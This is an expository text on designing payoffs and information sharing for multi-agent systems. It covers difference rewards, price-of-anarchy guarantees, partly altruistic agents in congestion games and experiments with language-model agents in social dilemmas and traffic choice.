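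Difference rewards therefore leave the agents stuck too. In the first row, switching would lower agent 1's reward from 1 to 0.99, or agent 2's from 0.01 to 0. In any problem, when one agent changes its action, "group welfare without this agent" stays the same, so its difference reward changes by exactly as much as group welfare does. The two payoffs therefore have the same equilibria. Tumer and Agogino say in their abstract that such payoffs align the equilibrium with the optimum, but their analysis shows only that the equilibria are local maxima of group welfare.

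### Payoffs that guarantee more than half

In a covering problem, agents choose what to cover, and covering something twice adds nothing. Examples include placing sensors and choosing which films to store at which base station. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) work out the price of anarchy for benefits, which is the share of the best possible value that the worst equilibrium is guaranteed to deliver, when payoffs depend only on a task's value and the number of agents doing it.

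Write f(j) for the fraction of a task's value that each agent receives when j agents do it, with f(1) = 1 and no negative payments. For up to n agents, the guarantee is 1/W, where W is 1 plus the largest value, over all j from 1 to n − 1, of these three expressions:

- (j + 1) f(j + 1) − 1
- j f(j) − f(j + 1)
- j f(j + 1)

With difference rewards, known in this literature as the *marginal contribution*, an agent that duplicates another's work receives nothing, so f(2), f(3) and so on are all 0. The largest of the three expressions is then f(1) − f(2) = 1, so W = 2 and the guarantee is exactly half. In a companion paper with the same title, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) also cite a guarantee of half for difference rewards in the related problem of assigning vehicles to targets they may fail to hit.

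Under equal shares, f(j) = 1/j, so W = 2 − 1/n. The guarantee is two-thirds with two agents and falls towards half as the number of agents grows. The best rule guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for any number of agents. The table shows what each agent receives under the three rules for a task worth 1, with the best rule calculated for a very large group.

| Payoff rule | Alone | Two on the task | Three | Four | Guarantee for a large group |
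|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal shares | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Best rule | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 63% |

The best rule gives agents less than equal shares for duplicated work because equal shares can cause crowding. Suppose ten agents can all do one task worth 10, and each also has a separate task worth 0.99 that only it can do. With equal shares, if all ten choose the big task, each receives 1 and has no reason to switch. The total is then 10, but it would be 18.91 if one agent did the big task and the other nine did their own. Under the best rule for ten agents, each would receive only about 0.65 for sharing the big task and would leave. The reward for duplicated work therefore has to be large enough to move agents out of a poor arrangement, but small enough that they don't all choose the same task.

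According to Paccagnan and Marden, 63% is also the best that any fast algorithm can guarantee across a broader class of problems with diminishing returns. Results are usually much better than this minimum, as they were in Wesley and Brown's random problems.

Designing for the worst case could in principle make ordinary results worse, but Paccagnan and Marden found no sign of this in two simulations. In one, ten vehicles each chose between two of eleven targets, with an 80% chance of hitting the target they chose. Over 100,000 random problems, the worst equilibrium gave 71.5% of the optimal value with difference rewards, 74.4% with equal shares and 80.2% with the best rule. The corresponding guarantees were 55.6%, 56.8% and 68.8%. For every threshold up to 95% of the optimum, the best rule also produced fewer results below it than the other two rules did.

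In the other simulation, 100 base stations each stored five items from a catalogue of 1,000, and the aim was to meet as many requests as possible. The best rule beat equal shares both on average and in the worst case. In the setting with reported times, the stations always settled within 11 rounds of taking turns.

Payoffs of this kind can do much less when a task needs several agents at once. If each extra agent adds more than the one before, equal shares are as good as any rule, but they may guarantee only a small fraction of the best possible result. For example, the guarantee is only 10% when ten agents working together achieve 100 times as much as one. The agents may spread out over separate tasks, where none would gain by moving alone. Like the drivers who could not agree which way to pull over for an ambulance, they need a way to settle on the same choice.

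### Learning agents with partly selfish goals

To pay agents by the best rule, a designer has to know the value of each task and how many agents are doing it. A cruder remedy is to mix some self-interest into a shared goal. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, tested this on agents that belong to small teams within a larger group. An agent's *credo* is a set of three weights that add up to 1, and its payoff is

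self weight × own reward + team weight × team's average reward + system weight × whole group's average reward

Their main test used a game called Cleanup, with six agents in three teams of two. One half of the map is an orchard and the other is a river that fills with waste. An agent earns 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning, but apples grow only if the river is clean enough. Radke and colleagues gave all six agents the same weights, tried 21 combinations in steps of 0.2, and trained eight separate groups on each combination. The weights only redistribute rewards, so the average reward per agent is comparable across combinations.

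| Self | Team | System | Average reward per agent | Who did what in a typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 | Four cleaned, two picked |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 | Two cleaned, four picked |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 | Two cleaned, four picked |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 | Too little cleaning for the pickers |

Fully selfish agents did worst. The five best combinations all beat fully shared goals by about 30% or more. One was the mixture of 0.2 self and 0.8 system. The other four put most of the weight on the team: 1 team, 0.8 team with 0.2 self, 0.8 team with 0.2 system, and 0.6 team with 0.2 self and 0.2 system.

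The best-performing mixture of own and system reward puts a weight of 0.8 on the system reward, but this is an altruism weight of only 0.4 on the scale introduced at the start. The system reward is an average over all six agents, so an agent's own reward counts for 0.2 + 0.8/6, or about 0.33, and each other agent's reward counts for 0.8/6, or about 0.13. An apple collected by another agent therefore counts 40% as much as one the agent collects itself.

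Radke and colleagues attribute the result to the division of labour. When all six agents shared everything, the cleaners received as much from each apple as the agents that picked it, so they had little reason to learn to pick. The group settled with four cleaners and two pickers, who gathered over 700 apples each. A small self weight gave two cleaners enough reason to move to the orchard, while the other two still received enough from the pickers to keep cleaning. Mostly team-minded agents reached the same division because two of the three teams each learned to supply one cleaner and one picker. At a team weight of 0.6, only one team learned this split, and an agent on another team tried to free-ride on the cleaning.

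This looks like the poor equilibrium in the example with tasks x, y and w, but the researchers also suggest that each agent's contribution is harder to identify when more agents share the reward. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Difference rewards would have helped to do so, but they weren't included. In the runs shown, four pickers with about 600 apples each would give an average of 400 per agent. The reported average is 305.5, so it presumably includes runs in which the roles were less clear.

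Rewards were spread evenly in the winning mixtures, but Radke and colleagues measured them after the agents had shared them. That measure is fine for a designer who owns every agent. If the agents belonged to different users who kept the apples their own agents picked, the users whose agents did the cleaning would have nothing.

A second experiment suggests when some self-interest is likely to help. In it, 25 agents in five teams met in random pairs and chose whether to cooperate, which reduced an agent's own reward by 1, 2 or 3 and raised its partner's by 5. No other objective could beat fully shared goals in this game, because the best plan was for everyone to cooperate every time and there were no roles to divide. Full concern for the team alone produced cooperation in five of the nine versions of the game, even though self-interest or team interest favoured defection in most of them.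 In at least one version, nearly every agent also cooperated with members of other teams. A designer therefore has more reason to try giving some weight to self-interest when agents have to take different roles than when they all have to do the same thing. Radke and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights during training, which would make it important who controls them.

### Different priorities for different agents

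In Cleanup, all the agents had the same credo and learned their roles. In two papers from 2026, each agent instead learns its own priorities, while the designer judges the team by a common standard. These priorities determine which aspects of a job an agent should concentrate on, such as speed, safety or saving energy. They don't weigh the agent's interests against the group's, and no user gains or loses by them.

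Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with two self-driving cars at a junction without traffic lights. If both prioritise speed, they may crash, and if both prioritise safety, they may both wait. The pair does best when one leans towards speed and the other towards safety. In their method, each agent's payoff is the team's reward plus a weighted sum of more specific rewards. A planning component learns from the team's results to choose each agent's weights. An extra training term encourages the weights to differ between agents.

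In one test, two agents had to cover two landmarks. Their specific rewards were for approaching one landmark or the other, and the agents learned to prefer different ones. They succeeded every time, compared with 80% for the best of three standard methods that weighted the rewards equally for every agent. The advantage was smaller in simulated combat, where the success rates were 87% and 80% with eight soldiers on each side, and 97% for both with three on each side. These figures are averages over only three training runs.

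Wang and colleagues also compared learned weights with random and identical ones, and attributed the improvement to coordination rather than variety alone. Pushing the agents too hard to differ slowed learning. Training became unstable when the specific rewards counted for half as much as the team's reward, but worked well when they counted for a tenth or a fifth as much. Their theory shows that diverse priorities improve the team's results, but it assumes that each agent leans towards the parts of the job where it contributes more than average.

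Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to showing how much individual priorities help. Teams of two or three simulated agents had to complete a task while using little energy. The designer fixed the team's weights for these two aims. Each agent learned its own weights, which the method adjusted according to whether the resulting change in behaviour improved the team's results. The method also credited each agent for how much its action had helped with each aim, compared with the average of the actions it might have taken. This is the same idea as a difference reward with an average action as its baseline.

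One comparison method had this feedback on contributions but no individual priorities. Xia and Herrmann scored each method by the quality and range of the trade-offs it found between the two aims. Across four tasks, the method with feedback alone scored 4% to 15% higher than the best of three simpler methods without it, although the simpler methods also used a different learning algorithm. Adding individual priorities that changed with the situation raised the score by only another 0.4% to 1.6%, and the smallest gain was well within the variation between runs. On this evidence, a designer should first give agents feedback on their contributions, and only then consider giving them different priorities.

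## What happens when only some agents pursue the collective goal

A company that runs self-driving cars can choose how its own cars pick their routes, but everyone else will keep taking whichever route is fastest for them. Its designers face a *mixed population*, in which some agents pursue group welfare and others only their own objective. On some road networks, altruistic cars make the total delay longer than it would be if every car were selfish. Giving every agent a partly altruistic goal can also backfire, for a different reason.

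### What an altruistic road user minimises

Suppose a share x of all traffic uses a road, and the delay there is ℓ(x). A selfish road user considers only that delay. An altruistic one adds the delay it causes for the others on the road. Each bit of extra traffic lengthens the delay at the rate ℓ′(x), the slope of the delay curve, and this affects the whole share x, so

perceived cost = ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)

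On a road whose delay equals its share of traffic, like the second road in Pigou's example, the formula gives twice the actual delay. On a road with a fixed delay, a newcomer slows nobody down, so the formula gives just the delay. The formula assumes an altruism weight of 1. An agent with a smaller weight α multiplies the second term by α.

If everybody uses this formula, traffic settles into the best possible arrangement. In equilibrium, all the routes that people use have the same perceived cost, and no other route has a lower one. A route's perceived cost is what a little more traffic on it would add to the total, so no small shift of traffic can reduce the total delay. Provided each road's delay rises at a steady or increasing rate, an arrangement that no small shift can improve is also the best one overall. The two agents in the previous section that shared tasks x, y and w could get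 stuck because each switch was a big step, whereas a crowd of tiny road users can adjust by any amount. (A toll equal to x · ℓ′(x) would lead selfish drivers to the same arrangement, if they all valued time equally in money.)

### Why giving way can increase the total delay

The guarantee disappears when some traffic is selfish. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows this with three parallel links. The version below halves Brown's delays and makes link 1 slightly faster to avoid a tie. Half the traffic is altruistic and half is selfish.

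| Link | Delay | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | The altruistic half |
| 2 | Equal to its share of traffic | Everyone |
| 3 | 0.5 | The selfish half |

If the altruists behaved selfishly, they would all take link 2, and the other half would take link 3. The delay on each link would be 0.5, and the total delay would also be 0.5.

But to an altruist, link 2 has a perceived cost of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is more than 0.99, so some altruists move to link 1. If the selfish traffic stayed where it was, they would stop once link 2's share had fallen to 0.495, and the total delay would be lower by a tiny 0.000025. However, link 2 is now faster than link 3, so selfish users move in until its delay is back to 0.5. More altruists then leave and more selfish users replace them, until all the altruists are on link 1 and all the selfish users are on link 2. The total delay is now

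0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745

This is 49% higher than before, and nobody has gained. The selfish users still take 0.5, and the altruists take almost twice as long as they did. No altruist has a reason to go back, because the perceived cost of link 2 is still 1.

Each altruist correctly calculates its effect on the others if they keep to their routes, but ignores how they will respond. A fleet controller that predicted the response would keep its cars on link 2 and hold the total at 0.5. Central control alone is not enough. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) prove that if delays rise at a steady or increasing rate, one controller routing all the altruistic cars reaches the same equilibrium as altruistic cars that each choose their own route.

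Something similar could happen on the simulated computing cluster. If Omar's agent cancelled his dashboard checks to leave tokens for Nadia, a selfish agent could use up those tokens on jobs worth even less than the checks.

### How large the harm can be

Brown measures the harm with the *perversity index*, the total delay with some altruistic traffic divided by the total if all traffic were selfish, in the worst case over a class of networks. The main theorem covers *series-parallel* networks, which consist of single roads joined end to end or side by side. If delays rise in a straight line with traffic,

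perversity index = 1 + the smaller of the altruistic and selfish shares

The index therefore peaks at 1.5 when the population is evenly split. A fleet that makes up 10% of traffic can raise the total by at most 10%, and the same limit applies when selfish users make up only 10%.

The limit on the harm with a small fleet of altruists follows from the formula they use to compare routes. When delay rises linearly with traffic, the formula never counts a route as more than twice its actual delay, so an altruist will accept a route up to twice as slow as the one it would otherwise take. On series-parallel networks, then, the altruists' delays at most double, and the selfish users as a group are never slower than they would be if everyone were selfish. The harm shrinks when altruists are in the majority, because there are fewer selfish users to fill the space the altruists leave.

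The outcome is worse when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If delays can rise with the fourth power of traffic, altruists may accept a route five times as slow as the alternative, and the index reaches 3 at an even split.

The peak of 1.5 is higher than 4/3, the price of anarchy for purely selfish traffic with straight-line delays. Brown's title calls partial altruism "worse than complete selfishness" in this sense. With straight-line delays, this holds only when between a third and two-thirds of the traffic is selfish. The two ratios have different baselines and come from different networks. In the three-link example, the total delay of selfish traffic is only 0.005% above the minimum, so altruists could hardly improve it.

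### Networks on which altruism is safe

The result in the three-link example depends on who may use which link. If the altruists could also use link 3, they would choose it over link 1, and the total would stay at 0.5. With more altruists, the total would fall. If three-quarters of the traffic were altruistic, those users would take link 3 and the selfish quarter would take link 2, for a total of 0.4375, which is the lowest possible. In Pigou's two-road example, where everyone can use both roads, making 20% of drivers altruistic cuts the total from 1 to 0.84.

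Brown cites earlier work showing that altruists never increase the total delay on any set of parallel roads, provided everyone may use every road. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, extend this to series-parallel networks under two conditions:

- Every agent may use every route.
- No rule forbids any combination of roads that leads to the destination.

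If both hold, converting even a few more selfish agents to altruism never increases the total delay, although it may not reduce it either.

Hill and Brown also show what can go wrong if either condition fails. In one example, two units of traffic either pass through two stages, choosing between two roads at each, or take a bypass around both. Everyone has the same access, but a rule forbids one of the four combinations of roads. When all the traffic is selfish, it divides between two routes that take 2 each, for a total travel time of 4. If half of it becomes altruistic, the altruists switch to the bypass, which takes 3. The selfish half then moves to a route that combines the congested road from each stage and still takes 2. The total rises to 5, and again the altruists have lost time without saving anyone else any.

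Their other example is a version of the three-link network with steeper delays and two units of traffic. If the delay on the shared link rises as the dth power of traffic, the total goes from 2 to 2 + d, so the harm grows without limit as d increases.

Software agents often have unequal access to servers. One user may have an account with a cloud provider that another lacks, or data that must stay in one country. Altruism may not be safe for such agents, even though it works when everyone can use every server. Brown notes that altruists can also do harm on some more complex networks that are open to everyone.

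### Checking a particular network

According to Yi and Wei, Brown and Marden proved that any scheme that ignores a network's layout and helps on some networks must do harm on others. Yi and Wei therefore start from a fixed network and derive conditions under which fully altruistic cars reduce the total delay, increase it or leave it unchanged. They also prove that, with a delay formula that traffic engineers commonly use, every equilibrium has the same total delay. A designer who knows the network can then compute one total delay with the altruistic fleet and one without it.

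The three-link example shows how much this can depend on a single number. In the table below, only the delay on link 3 changes.

| Delay on link 3 | Total if all are selfish | Total if half are altruistic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.745 | +49% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.745 | +24% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.745 | −1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.745 | −17% |

When link 3 is slow, selfish users crowd onto link 2 and benefit greatly if the altruists leave it. They gain little from the altruists leaving when link 3 is fast.

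A designer could also lower the altruism weight. In the original example, altruists with a weight α assign link 2 a cost of 0.5 + 0.5α, so they move to link 1 only if α is above 0.98. A weight of 0.5 would avoid the harm. But if link 1's delay were 0.74, agents with that weight would move to it and raise the total from 0.5 to 0.62. A lower weight limits the possible harm by limiting how slow a route the agents will accept, but it also makes them pass up some detours that would have helped.

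### When agents choose whether to cooperate

Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, look beyond traffic to large populations in which every agent either cooperates or defects. Two of their examples are social dilemmas in which selfish agents always defect:

- In game A, two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 22.
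- In game B, the corresponding payoffs are 3 each, 2 each, and 1 and 6.

The table gives the average payoff at different levels of cooperation.

| Share cooperating | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 2 |
| 25% | 16.9 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 16 | 3 |
| 75% | 17.4 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 21 | 3 |

In game B, the first cooperators raise the average, so altruists cooperate until 75% of the population does, where the average is highest. In game A, a cooperator and a defector together get 23, far less than the 40 that two defectors get, so most mixtures of the two do worse than either extreme. The average is lowest at 47% cooperation and doesn't get back to 20, its level when everyone defects, until 94%.

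An altruist cooperates when one more cooperator would raise the average. In game A, one more would not raise it when fewer than 47% of agents cooperate, so a small group of altruists defects like everyone else and does no harm. If altruists make up 60% of the population, universal defection is still an equilibrium, but so is the outcome in which all the altruists cooperate. The average there is only 16.3, and each altruist keeps cooperating because stopping would lower it further. The worst equilibrium is at the point where the average is lowest, with a loss of 20%, although the slightest change in the number of cooperators would move the altruists away from it.

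Hill, Brown and Paarporn prove that, in games of this type, altruists can do harm only if the payoff curve dips in the middle, as in game A, and there are enough altruists. In these games, unlike in traffic, even a fully altruistic population can do worse than a selfish one. Before converting part of a population, a designer should estimate how well the group does at intermediate levels of cooperation. If there is a dip, it may be better to convert nearly everyone or no one.

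### When every agent is partly altruistic

A designer might try to avoid mixed populations by having every agent give the same partial weight to the collective goal. This works well when there are so many agents that each is a negligible part of the traffic. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) reports an earlier finding by Chen and Kempe that, in this case, the price of anarchy falls as altruism rises.

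The picture is less simple when there are only a few agents and each is a sizeable part of the load. For straight-line delays, Chen and colleagues give two formulas, the first of which comes from Caragiannis and co-authors:

worst equilibrium ÷ best possible total = (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), in the worst case

best equilibrium ÷ best possible total ≤ 2/(1 + α)

More altruism can thus make the worst equilibrium worse, but it makes the best one better. Bilò later found the exact worst-case value for the best equilibrium, which is somewhat lower than the bound. The table's last column, 4/(3 + α), applies when every agent picks a single resource from the same list.

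| Altruism weight α | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium, bound | Best equilibrium, exact | Worst equilibrium, single resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Altruism makes the worst case worse because it makes more states stable. When an agent switches actions, it may disturb many other agents. A selfish agent ignores this and switches whenever it gains, while an altruistic agent may decide not to switch because the disruption outweighs its own gain. Altruism therefore keeps the group in both good and bad states that selfish agents would have left.

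In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, three agents share three large servers and three small ones. The delay on a large server is twice the number of agents using it, and the delay on a small server equals the number of agents using it. Each agent can run its job compactly, on one large and one small server, or spread it over two large servers and one small one. If all three run compactly, they use different servers and each has a delay of 2 + 1 = 3, for a total of 9. If all three spread out, every large server has two agents, so each agent's delay is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the total is 27.

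Suppose all three agents have spread out and one can switch to its compact plan, which needs the large server the other two are already using. Switching would cut its own delay from 9 to 8 but raise the others' combined delay from 18 to 19. A selfish agent would switch. The other two would then also gain by switching, and the total delay would fall to 9. A fully altruistic agent would have no reason to switch, because its move would leave the total at 27.

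The effect can be much stronger when agents share a fixed cost. Suppose four agents with a weight of 0.5 equally split a subscription that costs 8, although another plan that would serve them just as well costs 1. A selfish agent would switch, because it would pay 1 instead of 2. But if only one agent switches, the group pays for both plans, and its total cost rises from 8 to 9. For an agent with a weight of 0.5, the personal saving cancels the extra cost to the group, so it has no incentive to switch. Chen and colleagues show that the worst equilibrium among n agents with weight α can cost n/(1 − α) times the minimum, which grows without limit as α approaches 1.

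In both examples, the best plan is also an equilibrium. Fully altruistic agents will never leave it, because no switch can lower the total. A designer who raises the weight should therefore also help the group reach a good state, for example by starting every agent on a good joint plan. Otherwise the agents may get stuck in a bad state.

### Limits of the single-resource result

Altruism is more reliable when each agent picks one server or road from the same list, as the last column of the table shows. Chen and colleagues prove that in this setting, if half of the agents are fully altruistic and half are selfish, the total delay in the worst equilibrium is at most 1.2 times the minimum, compared with 1.33 times when all are selfish. These results apply when each agent makes a definite choice. If agents choose at random, the ratio can be close to 2 whatever their weights.

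The agents also need to have the same options. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2018) gives an example with three agents and three resources. Each user's delay is 8 times the number of users on resources 1 and 2, and 4 times the number of users on resource 3. The first agent can use resource 1 or 2, and the other two can use resource 2 or 3. If the first agent is on resource 2 and the others share resource 3, the total delay is 24. (The paper gives 32, but its delay formulas give 24.) The best total is 20, with one agent on each resource. Even fully altruistic agents can fail to reach it, because the first agent must move to resource 1 before one of the others can take its place, and that first move leaves the total at 24.

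A mixed population may never settle. In another example from Hoefer and Skopalik, three selfish agents and one altruist choose between two identical servers. Each agent's delay is 4 if it is alone on a server, 8 if two agents share it and 9 if three do. With two agents on each server, the total delay is 32, and the altruist can lower it to 31 by joining the other pair. One of the selfish agents there then moves to the emptier server to cut its own delay from 9 to 8. That restores two agents on each server, and the altruist moves again. This can happen because a third user adds less delay than a second. If each added user increases the delay by the same amount, agents that take turns improving their choices always reach an equilibrium, whatever mixture of weights they have.

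Bilò warns that the worst-case ratio can grow without limit if agents give more weight to other users' costs than to their own user's. The weight α prevents this, since even at α = 1 an agent counts its own user's cost as much as anyone else's.

### What worst-case bounds leave out

A figure such as 1.5 or 3 describes the worst network or game that fits the assumptions, and often its worst equilibrium too. It does not measure how often real systems come close to that. Wesley and Brown's random problems, for example, were usually far from their worst case. There is no comparable survey here of how often altruists help or harm.

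Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, give one reason to expect worst-case equilibria to be uncommon. They study selfish agents, with and without tolls, and add up what each agent would lose by switching alone to its part of the best plan. In any game that reaches the worst-case ratio, this total is zero, because every agent is indifferent between its current choice and its part of the best plan. When the total is large, the equilibrium must be fairly efficient.

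The altruists in the three-server example are also indifferent to switching. If one switched at random, the total would stay at 27, but the next could then lower it to 21 by switching, and the last could lower it to 9. Occasional random switches might be enough to get such a group out of this position.

They would not help in the three-link traffic example, which has only one equilibrium. If some of the altruists went back to link 2, its perceived cost would be above 0.99 and they would leave again. However, the outcome is very sensitive to the delays. If link 1 took 1.01 instead of 0.99, the altruists would never leave link 2, and the total would be 0.5 instead of 0.745.

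## Deciding what data the agents should share

Changing what agents know can affect a group's results as much as changing their goals. Two experiments changed the agents' information but kept their goals the same. In the first, from 2026, adding one sentence to a traffic bulletin raised simulated commuters' average travel time from 64 to 95 minutes. In the second, agents missed 74% of their deadlines when they couldn't see how many requests each server had received and completed, and 20% when they could.

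### Why more data can hurt a group

An ideal decision-maker working alone never loses by receiving free data. It can still do whatever it would have done without the data, so it changes its plan only if it expects to gain. This argument fails in a group, because the other agents may react to the same data, and their reactions can harm an agent more than the better choice helps it.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) gives an early example in which identical people trade claims to next year's corn. Each will have 200 units if conditions are good and 80 if they aren't. Someone who secretly learns what conditions will be can sell the claims that will be worthless and buy the ones that will pay out. But if everyone learns it, prices adjust at once and each person ends up with the corn they would have had anyway. The forecast is therefore worthless to the community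 as a whole, even though it is valuable to someone who alone has it.

Public data can also do harm if it arrives before people have insured one another. Suppose two users have each reserved a different server, and one server will be down tonight, but neither user knows which. Both would agree to split whichever server stays up. If the operator publishes the maintenance schedule first, the user with the working server has no reason to agree. Hirshleifer shows that cautious people would pay to keep such news secret until they had traded. The news becomes useful to the community when people can change what they produce. For example, the schedule would help if both users could move their jobs to tomorrow.

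Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, found a different source of harm. In their model, each agent wants its action to be close to the truth and close to the other agents' actions. The number r is the weight it puts on matching the others. One agent's gain from matching is another's loss, so the group as a whole benefits only from accuracy. Each agent has a private estimate of the truth, and all of them see one shared estimate. If the private estimates have precision Q and the shared one has precision P (precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error), then

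average squared error = (P + (1 − r)²Q) ÷ (P + (1 − r)Q)²

A lone agent would weight the two estimates by their precision. An agent that tries to match the others gives the shared estimate extra weight because they have seen it too. As a result, any error in that estimate affects every agent. The table sets Q to 1 and r to 0.75.

| Precision of the shared estimate | Error of a lone agent | Error in the group |
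|---|---|---|
| None available | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

A poor shared estimate therefore leaves this group worse off than having none, while a good one helps. Svensson (2005), in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model in fact favours transparency. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) cites Svensson's finding that making the shared estimate more precise does harm only in very special circumstances. The formula supports this, because a slight improvement in the shared estimate can raise the error only if r is above one-half and the shared estimate is less than an eighth as precise as the private ones.

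Shared errors also matter when only the group's average has to be right. If 100 agents each estimate tomorrow's demand from their own data, their separate errors largely cancel out. If they all rely on one forecast, its error remains in the average however many agents there are.

### Facts, records and plans

Agents can share three kinds of data, which have different uses and risks:

- **Facts about the world** include a server's capacity, the remaining budget and the importance of Nadia's runs. They help each agent choose, but can send every agent to the same place.
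- **Records of behaviour** cover what other agents have done. Agents can use them to learn from others' discoveries and to spot free-riders, but also to copy bad habits.
- **Plans** cover what agents intend to do. They help agents avoid clashes and duplicated work, provided the agents keep to them.

The dashboard on the simulated computing cluster shows some facts and records, but no plans.

Sharing records of earlier choices can make agents' decisions less accurate. Suppose agents choose a supplier one after another, and each has some evidence of its own and can see the earlier choices. If the first two choose the same supplier, the third may sensibly follow them even though its own evidence favors another. Its choice then gives the fourth agent no new information, and a long line of agents can repeat an early mistake. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of such models,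 notes that letting agents observe more of one another can lower both accuracy and average welfare.

Sharing records can also encourage free-riding. *Information sharing may impede the success of environmental projects* models landowners who each pay to control a harmful species that spreads between their properties. Landowners who are told what their neighbours have contributed, and how much damage those neighbours have suffered, may leave the work to them.

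### Ten agents that could observe one another

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested how much agents should see of one another's behaviour. Ten copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, played six games of 20 rounds each. Every agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round. The researchers then added observation links, each letting one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. The agents could not exchange messages.

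Ten agents can have up to 90 links, because each can observe nine others. The main test varied the number of randomly placed links from 0 to 90 in seven steps, with 12 runs of each game at each step. Further tests varied the pattern and timing of the links, for a total of 1,080 runs. The scores below add up all the agents' payoffs, with later rounds counting slightly less. In the guessing game, the score measures distance from the target, so closer to zero is better.

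| Game | What each agent decides | Score with 0 links | Score with 90 links | Trend as links increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Take a safe reward or pay to try an unknown option | 1,823 | 2,031 | Better |
| Guessing | Pick a number so that all ten add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | Better |
| Stag hunt | Join a hunt that pays only if all ten join, or take a smaller sure reward | 2,082 | 2,408 | Unclear |
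| Public goods | Keep tokens or put them in a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 | Worse |
| Public goods with a threshold | Contribute to a project that pays only after reaching a hidden total | 3,628 | 2,793 | Worse |
| Crowded bar | Go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than seven go | 192 | 125 | Worse |

More visibility helped or made no clear difference in the first three games, where individual and group interests broadly agree. It hurt in the other three, which involve free-riding or congestion.

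The public-goods group did best with no links. Each token an agent put in the pool returned 0.5 to that agent and 4.5 to the other nine combined. Judging from the scores, agents contributed roughly 13 of their 20 tokens per round with no links and 6 with all 90. By the formula from the first section, an altruism weight of 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11, would be enough to make contributing worthwhile. A designer who owns all ten agents could therefore try changing the agents' goal before hiding data from them, although the experiment didn't test this.

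In the threshold game, the score fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70 and was lowest with 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that links spread free-riding but also helped the agents reach the threshold together. A designer who tested only two amounts of sharing could easily miss this pattern.

Imitation is the proposed explanation for the overall results, and the agents' individual decisions support it. In five games, agents moved towards the choices they had just seen other agents make, and responded less to agents they could not observe. In the public-goods game, when the observed agents' average contribution was 1 token higher, the observer's next contribution tended to be about 0.4 tokens higher. With this model, imitation mostly spread low contributions, though it could have spread generosity. In the bar game, agents instead moved away from what they had seen others do.

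To find out who should observe whom, the researchers arranged 40 links in four patterns. In the public-goods game, the group scored 8,870 when a few agents were hubs with many links, 8,761 when every agent had the same number, 8,032 in a well-mixed network and 6,189 in a "barbell" of two tight clusters joined by a bridge. The hub pattern did almost as well as having no links. The barbell also scored lowest in the other two games with conflicting interests, but only just below the equal-links pattern. In the first three games, the pattern made little or no difference.

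The barbell's poor result is surprising, because clusters can protect cooperation in evolutionary models. Cooperators in a cluster benefit one another and can outcompete the free-riders around them. Ilami and Heydari's agents don't replace one another according to success, so a cluster may reinforce whatever its members are doing. Four patterns are too few to show which feature of the barbell caused the harm. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) finds that network structure can also determine whether information helps or hurts in economic models.

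All of these results come from one small model. Only one game involved congestion, and the researchers had tuned the games so that information could make a difference. The difference in results between the two groups of games is a good reason to test visibility in a real system, but it doesn't predict how a larger model would behave.

### A warning that kept agents on the crowded road

Agents may also make the same choice because they have all read the same message. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated 50 commuters with copies of GPT-5.4 mini. Each day for 60 days, every agent chose one of two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on that road, so an even split meant 60 minutes for everyone. Each agent remembered its own recent trips, and the researchers varied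 the daily bulletin the agents received.

| Daily bulletin | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road | 95 minutes |

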